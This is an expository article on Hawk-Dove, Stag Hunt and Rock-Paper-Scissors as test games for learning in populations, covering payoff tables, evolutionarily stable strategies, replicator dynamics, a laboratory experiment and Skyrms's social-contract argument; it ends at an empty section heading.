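# Hawk-Dove, Stag Hunt and Rock-Paper-Scissors as test games for learning in populations

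## Games, populations and the replicator equation

Hawk-Dove, Stag Hunt and Rock-Paper-Scissors are small games from evolutionary game theory, which studies mathematically how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on how common the others are. A game consists of the players, the actions open to each of them, and the payoffs for every combination of actions. Biologists usually read the payoffs as offspring, economists as income or satisfaction, and computer scientists as the reward that a learning program tries to increase. The three games have only two or three actions each, but the populations that play them behave very differently. A Hawk-Dove population settles into a mixture of both actions, a Stag Hunt population ends with everyone playing the same one of its two actions, and a Rock-Paper-Scissors population tends to cycle through its three actions.

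The field grew out of questions about animals. In 1930 the statistician R. A. Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females. The rarer sex leaves more grandchildren per head, so a surplus of either sex corrects itself. Fisher did not frame this as a game, but in 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used a game to explain why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) recounts how they showed that selection acting on individuals is enough to keep a population from consisting only of fighters. The usual explanation had been that all-out fighting would be bad for the species. Their game was Hawk-Dove, although they first called the peaceful type a "Mouse".

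### Three payoff tables

A two-player game is symmetric when both players have the same actions and the same payoffs, so it doesn't matter who is player 1. One table then describes the whole game. In the tables below, each entry is the payoff to the player who chooses the row when the other chooses the column.

In Hawk-Dove, two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares the prize with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win, and the loser's injury lowers its payoff by C, so each has an expected payoff of (V − C)/2.

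| Hawk-Dove | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

C is larger than V, so a fight between Hawks is worse than walking away. If V were larger, Hawk would be the better action against both Hawks and Doves, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Economists often call the Hawk-Dove game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In another version, the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift that blocks the road. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but would shovel alone rather than spend the night in the car. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review for physicists by Szabó and Fáth, treats all three games as mathematically equivalent. Payoffs are also set differently from paper to paper. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*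 (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024), a simulation study later published as *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sets V at 2 and uses f for the negative payoff each Hawk receives when two meet, so C = 2 − 2f.

Stag Hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755. In it, a party of hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare.

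| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | s | 0 |
| **Hare** | 1 | 1 |

Here s is greater than 1. A hare is worth 1 whatever the other hunter does, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Some versions keep the same pattern of incentives but give Hare a higher payoff when the other hunter chooses Stag. Szabó and Fáth, for example, set it at 2 in that case and give each hunter 3 when both choose Stag.

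Rock-Paper-Scissors needs three rows. A win pays w, a loss costs l, and a tie pays 0.

| Rock-Paper-Scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −l | w |
| **Paper** | w | 0 | −l |
| **Scissors** | −l | w | 0 |

In the usual version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, w and l are equal, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. When they differ, their relative size determines whether the population's cycles spiral inwards or outwards.

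### Equilibrium and resistance to invasion

A policy is the set of probabilities with which an individual picks each action. It is pure if one action has probability 1 and mixed otherwise. If there are two actions, a single number describes the policy, such as the probability of playing Hawk. The payoff of policy p against policy q, written u(p, q), is the average of the table's entries, weighted by the probability of each pair of actions.

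The standard model of many such players meeting at random makes some strong simplifying assumptions. The population is very large, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and players change their behaviour rarely compared with how often they play, so these changes depend on average payoffs rather than luck in a single meeting. Szabó and Fáth point out that under these conditions each player in effect faces one representative opponent whose mixed policy is the population state, the share of each action across the whole population.

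A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player gains by being the only one to change. Stag Hunt has two equilibria in pure policies, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and a third in mixed policies. Hawk-Dove also has two in pure policies, where one player is the Hawk and the other the Dove, and a third where both use the same mixed policy, playing Hawk with probability V/C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) states that Hawk-Dove has no pure equilibrium, which is true only of equilibria in which both players do the same thing. Those are the relevant equilibria for a population, since strangers who meet at random have no way to settle which of them will be the Hawk. Rock-Paper-Scissors has one equilibrium, in which each action has probability one third.

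Nash equilibrium is too weak a condition to guarantee stability in a population. Suppose a game has actions A and B, and a pair earns 2 each if both choose A and 1 each otherwise. A population in which everyone plays B is in equilibrium, because a single newcomer who plays A also earns 1 and so gains nothing. But the newcomer loses nothing either, and once there are two A players, they will sometimes meet and earn 2, so A spreads.

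Maynard Smith and Price wanted a condition that rules this out. Let nearly everyone use policy p, and let a small share ε of the population use some other policy q. Any given opponent is then a p-player with probability 1 − ε and a q-player with probability ε. The p-players earn more than the newcomers if

(1 − ε)[u(p, p) − u(q, p)] + ε[u(p, q) − u(q, q)] > 0.

When ε is tiny, the bracket on the left settles the matter unless it is exactly zero, in which case everything depends on the bracket on the right. Hence the two-part test. A policy p is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other policy q,

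- u(p, p) ≥ u(q, p), so that the newcomer does no better against the established policy than the established policy does against itself (the equilibrium condition);
- and, where those two payoffs are equal, u(p, q) > u(q, q), so that the established policy does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against its own kind (the stability condition).

Both pure policies in Stag Hunt are ESSs. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters earns 1 instead of s, and a lone stag hunter among hare hunters earns 0 instead of 1. Neither pure policy is an ESS in Hawk-Dove, because a Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn less than 0, and a Hawk among Doves earns V while the Doves earn V/2. Only the mixed policy is an ESS, and it needs the stability condition because every newcomer does exactly as well against it as it does against itself. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, with w equal to l,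 the mixed policy fails the stability condition. Playing all three actions equally often earns 0 against Rock, and so does Rock against Rock, so the strict inequality doesn't hold and the game has no ESS.

### The replicator equation

The ESS test deals with rare newcomers. It gives no account of where a population goes from an arbitrary starting point, or by what route. For that one needs a rule of motion, and the most widely used is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. In words, the share of an action grows, in proportion to its present size, at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. In symbols,

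dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where xᵢ is the share of action i, uᵢ is the payoff that action i currently earns on average, and ū is the average over everyone.

In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, two Hawks get −1 each, a Hawk gets 2 from a Dove, a Dove gets 0 from a Hawk, and two Doves get 1 each. If 20 per cent of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk meets another Hawk a fifth of the time and earns 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 on average. A Dove earns 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the population average is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92. The share of Hawks therefore changes at the rate 0.2 × (1.4 − 0.92) = 0.096, and the share of Doves at 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.92) = −0.096. After a tenth of a unit of time, the share of Hawks has risen from 20 per cent to just under 21. If the population starts with 80 per cent Hawks instead, their share changes at the rate −0.096, so it initially falls as fast as it rose from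 20 per cent.

Because xᵢ multiplies everything else in the equation, an action that nobody plays stays at zero, however well it would do. Adding the same amount to every entry in one column of the payoff table does not change the dynamics, since it raises all payoffs and the average equally. The dynamics therefore depend only on how the actions' payoffs compare with one another against a given opponent.

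The replicator equation can describe both genetic and cultural evolution. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) derives it for individuals that reproduce at a rate proportional to their payoff. The paper also derives it for a population in which nobody is born or dies, and individuals instead imitate better-performing actions with a probability proportional to the gain they can expect.

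The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins instead with separate generations. An action's share in the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by average fitness, where fitness is a base level plus the payoff from the game. With a base level of 5, the Hawks in the example have fitness 6.4 against an average of 5.92, so their share rises from 20 per cent to about 21.6 per cent in one generation. A higher base level would make this step smaller, because the payoffs would be a smaller part of fitness.

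These results assume a population so large that chance averages out. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the actions, even where the equation predicts a lasting mixture, though Traulsen and Hauert note that the expected time until this happens grows exponentially with population size.

### Four patterns with two actions, and cycles with three

Write a general two-action game as follows.

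| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | a | b |
| **B** | c | d |

If a share x of the population plays A, the payoff advantage of A over B is (a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x), and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)].

Mintz and Fu (2022) observe in *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* that the expression in square brackets is a straight line. It runs from b − d, where almost everyone plays B, to a − c, where almost everyone plays A. Unless it is zero throughout, it can cross zero only once. So knowing which action does better against A and which does better against B is enough to tell which way the population moves from any starting point.

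| Better against A | Better against B | What the population does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A takes over | Prisoner's Dilemma, with A as Defect |
| B | B | B takes over | Prisoner's Dilemma, with A as Cooperate |
| B | A | Settles at a stable mix | Hawk-Dove |
| A | B | Ends at all A or all B | Stag Hunt |

The table covers every case except ties. Hawk-Dove's place in it follows from each action doing best when it is rare. In Stag Hunt, each action does best when it is common, so both uniform states are stable, with an unstable point between them at a share of 1/s stag hunters. Each side of that point is a basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which a population ends at a given outcome.

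No choice of a, b, c and d produces a cycle. The population state is a single number, and the equation gives one direction of change at each value, but a cycle would have to pass through some value in both directions.

This argument assumes a single population and smooth motion. When two separate groups play each other, the state consists of two numbers, so cycles are possible even with two actions each. The standard case is Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* that pairs of fast learners in games of this kind often cycle, and that their behaviour can even become chaotic.

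In a single population playing a symmetric game, the state can cycle only if there are at least three actions. With three, the state is a point in a triangle and can move around a loop. Szabó and Fáth report 19 distinct patterns of motion for three actions, and about 50 once ties are included. Rock-Paper-Scissors is a useful test case because it isolates the cyclic part of this behavior, with each action beating one of the others and losing to the third.

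### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is less informative

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous two-action game, is not in this set. In it, each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Defect is therefore a dominant action, and under the replicator equation the share of cooperators falls toward zero from every mixed starting point.

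Hawk-Dove is poorly suited to distinguishing learning processes. Any process in which the action with the higher payoff always grows faster reaches the same end state from any mixed start, so we can infer almost nothing from that state about the process or its starting point. Such processes differ only in how quickly they get there. In Stag Hunt, by contrast, a change in how players learn can move the boundary between the two basins of attraction and so change the outcome. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, it can determine whether the population ever settles.

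Pangallo and colleagues studied two-player games under a family of learning rules, ranging from simple reinforcement of what has paid off to forming beliefs about the opponent. When players adjust quickly, learning settles at a single point close to the Nash equilibrium in games with a dominant action, settles at one of several points in games like Stag Hunt, and cycles or becomes chaotic in games like Matching Pennies. These differences vanish when players are insensitive enough to payoffs or forget the past fast enough, because they then choose more or less at random in any game. Even a Prisoner's Dilemma can then settle far from its equilibrium, so it has some use for testing learning rules, though it is less sensitive than the other games. It is popular more as a way to study what would have to change for cooperation to survive.

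The sign table is limited because the replicator equation leaves out differences in reproduction that come from outside the game. Tarnita and Traulsen include these differences by giving each type its own growth rate. In one of their examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators die out when both types grow at the rate 1, but the two types coexist when the cooperators' rate is 1.5. This is a serious objection to predicting outcomes from the payoff table for animals or microbes that differ in more than one trait. The objection is weaker for simulated learners, because the experimenter can make sure that only the game affects the outcome.

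### Shares, policies and learning rules

The replicator equation tracks only the share of each action in the population. At least two other things can change, and studies of learning in populations are hard to compare unless we distinguish these changes from one another.

If half of all moves in a population of a thousand are Hawk, again in the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, the population might be polymorphic, with members following different policies, such as 500 who always play Hawk and 500 who always play Dove. Or it might be monomorphic, with all thousand members tossing a coin to choose each move. A player faces the same mix of moves in either case, and the average payoffs are the same. In classical models the members have fixed policies, and the shares of Hawk and Dove change only because some types leave more copies than others. In the simulations of Bouteiller and colleagues,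 the shares change because every individual persists and adjusts its own policy after each meeting.

Individuals change their policies after experience by following learning rules, which Szabó and Fáth call "meta-strategies". Most models give everyone the same fixed rule, though Szabó and Fáth concede that this may not always be justified. A model can instead let selection act on the rule too, as Mintz and Fu do with the rate at which individuals try new behaviour.

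Each of these can change while another stays the same. If the thousand coin-tossers gradually became 500 players who always play Hawk and 500 who always play Dove, every policy in the population would have changed, but the shares of the actions alone would show no change.

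## Hawk-Dove: conflict and a stable mix of behaviour

Fights within a species are often restrained. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together, but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight. This restraint is surprising because a male that beats a rival gains mates, territory or rank, and so tends to leave more offspring. One might therefore expect natural selection to produce the deadliest weapons and the greatest readiness to use them.

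Maynard Smith and Price, in *The logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), objected to the usual explanation that animals show restraint in fights for the good of the species, arguing that selection between whole groups works only in rather special circumstances. They used a computer simulation to test whether restraint could benefit the individual animal that shows it.

### Five ways to fight

In their model, two animals take turns to move. Each can use a conventional tactic, which rarely does harm, or a dangerous one, or it can retreat and lose. Each dangerous move has a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, who then has to retreat. The winner gets 60 points. A serious injury costs 100 and a scratch costs 2, and animals that escape serious injury earn up to 20 more if the fight is short. Maynard Smith and Price compared five strategies, by which they meant complete plans for a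 fight:

- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats at once from an opponent that does.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, until it wins or suffers a serious injury.
- Bully attacks first, but backs down if the opponent keeps hitting back.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless attacked, and then hits back.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, but occasionally tries a dangerous move and keeps going if the opponent doesn't respond in kind.

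The simulation covered 2,000 fights for each pairing of strategies. Each row of the table shows the average payoffs that the five strategies earn in a population consisting almost entirely of one strategy.

| Population of | Payoff to Mouse | Payoff to Hawk | Payoff to Bully | Payoff to Retaliator | Payoff to Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mice** | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
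| **Hawks** | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| **Bullies** | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| **Retaliators** | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| **Prober-Retaliators** | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5 while a Mouse averages 19.5 by running away, so Mice can invade. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator averages 29.0, which only Mouse equals and no strategy exceeds.

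Maynard Smith and Price therefore called Retaliator an evolutionarily stable strategy, but it narrowly fails the strict definition. The second condition requires Retaliator to do better against Mouse than Mouse does against itself, and both earn 29.0 because neither ever starts a dangerous exchange. Mice can thus become more common by chance, and Prober-Retaliator exploits them. If a share m of a Retaliator population consists of Mice, Prober-Retaliator earns 26.9(1 − m) + 56.7m against Retaliator's 29.0, so it earns more once m passes about 7 per cent. Maynard Smith and Price expected a population to end up consisting mainly of Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators, both of which usually fight conventionally and hit back when attacked.

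Restraint is advantageous in this model because retaliation harms Hawks, and because an animal that retreats unhurt can compete again later. It would not be advantageous for every species. If a single dangerous move caused serious injury 90 per cent of the time, the animal that struck first would usually win, and Hawk would be an ESS. Hawk would also do best if retreating were as harmful as a serious injury, as it might be for an animal that fights only once in its life.

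The two-action Hawk-Dove game is a later simplification that keeps Hawk and Mouse, renames Mouse as Dove, and leaves out retaliation. This omission changes the result considerably. With only the Hawks and Mice from the table, Hawks and Mice have equal payoffs when 57 per cent of the population are Hawks, and about a third of all meetings are then fights between two Hawks. The simple game is a poor explanation of why deer hold back, but it does explain how aggressive and peaceful behaviour can persist side by side.

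### Why the share of Hawks settles at V/C

Let x be the share of Hawks, with the prize V and the injury cost C as before. A Hawk meets another Hawk with probability x and a Dove with probability 1 − x, so its average payoff is

x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V.

A Dove gets nothing from Hawks and V/2 from other Doves, which gives it (1 − x)V/2. Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves

(V − Cx)/2.

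This is positive when x is below V/C and negative when x is above it. Hawks therefore spread when rare and decline when common, and the population settles at x = V/C. With V = 2 and C = 4, half the population plays Hawk. A Hawk then earns −1 half the time and 2 the other half, or 0.5 on average. A Dove earns 0 or 1 equally often, which also averages 0.5.

If every animal played Dove, nobody would fight and each would earn 1, twice the average payoff at the stable mix. In general, the average payoff is V/2 among Doves and (V/2)(1 − V/C) at the mix. But a population of Doves is unstable because Hawks can invade it.

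The loss shrinks as C grows. If C doubles from 4 to 8, the share of Hawks falls from a half to a quarter and the average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Each fight does twice the damage, but there are only a quarter as many fights, since a fight needs two Hawks.

### Two populations instead of one

All this assumes that any animal can meet any other. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, give the example of house sales, where buyers bargain only with sellers. A Hawk insists on a better price, and a Dove gives way to close the deal. If two Hawks meet, the sale will probably fall through.

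Let x now be the share of Hawks among buyers and y the share among sellers. How well a buyer does by playing Hawk depends only on y, and how well a seller does depends only on x. For V = 1 and C = 2, the replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(½ − y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(½ − x).

Neither share changes if both equal one half, but that balance is now unstable. Suppose that 55 per cent of buyers and 45 per cent of sellers play Hawk. Buyers meet Hawks less than half the time, so Hawk gives them a higher payoff than Dove, and their share of Hawks, x, rises at a rate of about 0.012. Sellers meet Hawks more than half the time, so Dove gives them the higher payoff, and their share of Hawks, y, falls at the same rate. The gap widens until every buyer is a Hawk and every seller a Dove. If the sellers had started with a slightly larger share of Hawks than the buyers, every seller would have become a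 Hawk and every buyer a Dove.

In a single population, a surplus of Hawks makes Hawk a worse choice for that same population. With two populations, a surplus of Hawks in one makes Hawk a worse choice in the other. The second population then plays Dove more often, which makes Hawk a better choice in the first. The populations reach the mix only if x and y start exactly equal and stay equal, in which case the two equations reduce to the single-population equation.

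Even slight randomness can upset the balance. In *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2018) simulated two players repeatedly playing this game against each other. Each adjusted its probability of playing Hawk after observing a batch of rounds. Both probabilities started at 0.1 and at first rose together towards one half. Then small sampling errors separated them, until one player always played Hawk and the other always played Dove. Larger batches delayed the separation, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the batch size.

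When the two sides specialise, nobody fights, so the average payoff is V/2, the same as among Doves. But one side gets V every time and the other gets nothing.

As Arigapudi and colleagues note, two populations reach this outcome from almost any starting point under any rule that always makes the action with the higher payoff more common. Their own model breaks that condition because newcomers see what a few opponents did and choose the best reply to this small sample. Suppose that nearly all buyers are Hawks and nearly all sellers are Doves, with a small share ε of exceptions on each side. A newcomer who observes k opponents has a chance of roughly kε of seeing an exception. If a single exception changes the newcomer's choice, exceptions can multiply.

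This drives the populations away from specialisation only if many newcomers have small samples, some have larger ones, and V/C is not too close to one half. The populations then settle at a mix in which Hawks often meet each other. If all newcomers have samples of the same size, with at least two observations, the populations specialise as usual. In *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics*, Arigapudi and Heller later found stable mixing when agents instead compare the payoffs from a few trials of each action. The collapse of the mix is therefore a firm result for well-informed players, but a much weaker one for players who judge by a few encounters.

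### Owners and intruders

A single population can also avoid fights if its members can tell two roles apart. In a territorial dispute, for example, one animal usually arrived first, and the two won't fight if everyone plays Hawk as the owner and Dove as the intruder. *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2016) treats this rule as one of four pure strategies, each assigning an action to each role.

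With V = 2 and C = 4, an animal that follows the convention earns 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 1 if it is in each role equally often. An animal that always plays Hawk also earns 2 as owner, but it gets into a fight whenever it intrudes and earns −1, for an average of 0.5. One that always plays Dove earns 1 as owner and 0 as intruder, also averaging 0.5, so neither strategy can invade. Owners meet only intruders, so the roles have the same effect as two separate populations, except that each animal is sometimes the owner and gets the advantage then.

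The opposite convention, in which owners give way to intruders, passes the same test. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, proved this for contests won by whichever animal is prepared to wait longer. Any difference that both contestants can recognise can serve as the basis for a convention, even if it doesn't affect who would win, and whichever convention takes hold first will persist.

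Maynard Smith's best example came from Hans Kummer's work on hamadryas baboons. Kummer put a male and an unfamiliar female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When the second male entered the enclosure, he left the pair alone. Later, Kummer repeated the experiment with the same two males in opposite roles and a different female, and again the first arrival kept her. This rules out a difference in strength between the males as the explanation, but a male who has already formed a bond may value the female more and so be willing to fight harder for her.

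Field biologists have worked hard to show that owners have more to lose. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, replied that sometimes they do and sometimes they don't, but that ownership would settle the contest either way. That is true in the model, but it leaves open whether animals of a particular species are following a convention or responding to a real difference in what is at stake. Size raises a similar problem. Funnel-web spiders vibrate the web early in a fight, which reveals which is heavier, and the lighter one retreats. Researchers could turn a likely loser into a winner by gluing a small lead weight to its back, so the spiders clearly respond to the cue. But weight, unlike ownership, may also be a fair guide to which spider would win a fight.

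### A laboratory test with people

The predicted contrast between one population and two can be tested cleanly, because the payoffs stay the same and only the matching changes. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested it in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, with students in eight sessions, seven with 12 participants and one with 10. They set V at 12 and C at 18 and added 3 to every payoff. Two Hawks therefore earned 0 each and two Doves earned 9 each. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 15 and the Dove earned 3.

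Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. At the start of each period, the computer randomly assigned every participant one of two actions, neutrally labelled A and B. Participants could then switch as often as they liked. A screen showed their current earnings and the average behaviour of their opponents. For ten periods, the session formed one population, and each participant played against everyone else. For the other ten, it was split into two equal populations, and each participant played only against members of the other one. Four sessions began with one population and four with two. The instructions described both arrangements but never identified the one in use.

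| Estimate for the end of a period | One population: theory | One population: observed | Two populations: theory | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share playing Hawk | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in Hawk play between the two halves | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Inequality of earnings (Gini coefficient) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

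For one population, chance alone would produce the 21-point gap between two groups of six. A Gini coefficient of 0 means everyone earns the same.

The results for one population match the theory almost exactly. With two populations, behaviour moved clearly in the predicted direction but did not fully reach the predicted outcome within two minutes. By then, one or two players in the more peaceful population were typically still playing Hawk. Players in that population had good reason to resist full specialisation, which would have left them with 3 points to the others' 15. There were also signs of spite. In each period with two populations, the share of Hawks jumped at the start and then began to fall, even after participants had been through the process several times.

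Because the starting actions were random, Oprea and colleagues could examine which side became the Hawks. When the draw put one side above the two-thirds mark and the other below it, matching the previous period's outcome, the same side became the Hawks again in 17 of 19 cases. When the draw favoured the other side, the old pattern returned in only 9 of 20. The starting actions therefore affected the result, as expected from the theory, but so did the previous period's outcome.

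Earlier experiments had found much weaker specialisation. Friedman had people make 10 to 16 simultaneous choices in a row, and his two-population games came within one player of full specialisation only 14 per cent of the time. The continuous format gave behaviour more time to settle, but it also made the players unusually well informed. Arigapudi and colleagues predict that the mix could survive for some payoffs if people saw only their own opponent's behaviour.

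Benndorf, Martinez Martinez and Normann extended the design to cases where players meet both their own group and the other one. Under the replicator equation, the equal mix becomes unstable once more than half of a player's interactions are with the other group. When players meet only the other group, their experimental results agree with those of Oprea and colleagues.

### Who produces the mix?

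Maynard Smith pointed out in 1974 that the stable share of Hawk play in a mixed ESS can come from identical individuals who each mix Hawk and Dove, or from a blend of pure Hawks and pure Doves. The students in Santa Cruz seem to have been closer to a blend, as Oprea and colleagues found that many of them specialised in one action. In the one-population periods, only about 60 per cent of them were playing the action with the higher payoff at any given moment, because by then the two payoffs were almost equal.

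The replicator equation doesn't favour either arrangement. Karev (2018), in *Evolutionary games*, extended it to populations in which every member inherits its own probability p of playing Hawk. In Hawk-Dove, the overall share of Hawk play then changes at the rate

dx/dt = Var(p) × (V − Cx)/2,

where Var(p) is the variance of p, a measure of how much individuals differ. Take V = 2, C = 4 and a population in which 20 per cent of moves are Hawk. If it consists of pure Hawks and pure Doves, the variance is 0.16 and the share of Hawk play grows at a rate of 0.096. If half the members play Hawk 10 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent, the variance is only 0.01, and growth is sixteen times slower. A population of identical individuals doesn't move at all until a mutant appears.

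Once the share of Hawk play reaches V/C, every policy has the same payoff and selection stops. All the initial policies remain, but in different proportions. Karev calls this "selection of everybody" and contrasts it with the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, where selection concentrates the population on one policy.

In a finite population, births and deaths are partly random, so chance can determine which of several equally fit policies prevails. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, analysed competition among pure Hawks, pure Doves and mixers. They set C = 2V, so that the stable share of Hawk play is one half and the mixers play each action half the time. Individuals meet in random pairs, and one replaces the other with a copy of itself. The one with the higher payoff is slightly more likely to replace the other. Selection quickly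 makes pure Hawks and pure Doves equally common, but this balance can hold with any number of mixers.

Earlier theorists thought that mixers were certain to take over a large population. They argued, often under the name "trembling hand", that small random disturbances would keep upsetting the balance between Hawks and Doves, and that each correction would increase the share of mixers until only mixers remained. Corrections do have this effect. A mixer's payoff here is always midway between a Hawk's and a Dove's, so under the replicator equation, selection does not change the number of Hawks times the number of Doves, divided by the square of the number of mixers. Suppose all three types start at one third of the population, and chance then raises Hawks to 40 per cent and lowers Doves to 26.7 per cent. When selection has made Hawks and Doves equal again, mixers have risen from 33.3 to 33.8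 per cent.

Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, simulated a finite Hawk-Dove population and found that mixed strategists were more likely than pure strategists to take over, but not certain to, however large the population was. Nunn and colleagues explain that the random events that give mixed strategists their small advantage also directly raise or lower their number. Both effects weaken in the same proportion as the population grows, so the contest takes longer but the odds don't change.

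If y is the share of pure Doves at the start, with as many pure Hawks, Nunn and colleagues put the probability that mixers take over at

1 − g(y)/g(½), where g(y) = 1 − (1 + y)e^(−y).

If the population starts in equal thirds, g(⅓) is 0.0446 and g(½) is 0.0902, so the probability that the mixers win is about 0.51. By chance alone, the probability would be one third. The exact figure may need correcting, since a recalculation from the same model's selection and noise terms gives 1 − 4y², or 0.56. Under either formula, the mixers win roughly half the time from this start, regardless of population size.

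Over longer periods, new mutants affect which policies persist. A single mixer has a small chance of taking over a population of pure Hawks and Doves, while a few Hawks and Doves have a far smaller chance of taking over a population of mixers. Nunn and colleagues would expect mixers to predominate eventually if these were the only three policies. When other mixed policies are available, the outcome depends on which policies are already present. If everyone plays Hawk less often than V/C, selection pushes the population towards V/C, and the push is stronger in larger populations. If pure Hawks are also present, the push on everyone else is weak and no longer grows with population size. Very different types can then coexist for a time that increases exponentially with population size.

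Orzack and Hines (2005) had already argued in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation* that the effects of finite population size that favour a uniform population are as strong as those that oppose it. In their simulations, uniformity evolved much less often than earlier work had reported, and its probability depended on population size, the type of competition and the policies present at the start. The independence from size that Nunn and colleagues derive applies to large populations under one copying rule, so it may not hold for small groups or other types of competition.

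## Stag Hunt: two stable outcomes, one better for everyone

In Stag Hunt, unlike in a single Hawk-Dove population, the outcome depends on how many players hunt stag at the start. Everyone would be better off if they all hunted stag, but a population of hare hunters can't easily switch.

Rousseau told the story to show how little early people could rely on one another. He wrote that if a hare came within reach of one of the hunters, the man would chase it "without scruple", even though his companions would lose the deer. In the game, a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay, since his share of the deer is worth more than a hare. Rousseau did not say how much either animal was worth or how likely the hunt was to succeed if everyone stayed, so the game is only one reading of his story.

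### Trust and temptation

The philosopher Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, argued that social contract theory should pay more attention to this game and less to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The state of nature must be an equilibrium, because otherwise people could leave it by each doing what was best for himself, and there would be no problem to solve. The social contract must also be an equilibrium, or it would not last. Stag Hunt has both equilibria, whereas the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only mutual defection.

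Skyrms found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, who get nowhere unless both pull. Hume also observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. A stag hunt is likewise harder to sustain in a larger group. Suppose that a share of the deer is worth four hares, that the hunt fails if anyone leaves, and that each of the other hunters independently stays with the same probability. Staying is then worthwhile if that probability is above 25 per cent with two hunters, 86 per cent with ten, and 99.8 per cent with a thousand.

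One reply is that Stag Hunt leaves out the temptation to cheat. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, though in much of real life people do. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) uses another rowing boat to show that a small change can introduce this temptation. Two men sitting side by side with one oar each are in a Stag Hunt, because one man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles. If each has a pair of oars and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each wants to row whatever the other does. If they have the same oars but no dinner is waiting, each may prefer to leave the work to the other, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma.

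Skyrms's answer to the temptation problem is that people often meet again. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator earns 1. Each round has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another, so the game lasts two and a half rounds on average. Players either follow a policy called Trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good, or always defect. The expected payoffs of these two policies over the whole game are as follows.

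| | Trigger | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Always Defect** | 7 | 5 |

This is a Stag Hunt, with Always Defect as the safe action. Trigger is the better choice if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to use it too. If the chance of another round rises to 90 per cent, that threshold falls to one in nine. If the chance of another round is below 50 per cent, Always Defect is better against both policies and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. The objection therefore holds when people are unlikely to deal with each other again. When they are likely to, fear of retaliation can remove the temptation to defect, but each player still needs some confidence that the other will cooperate.

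### The threshold

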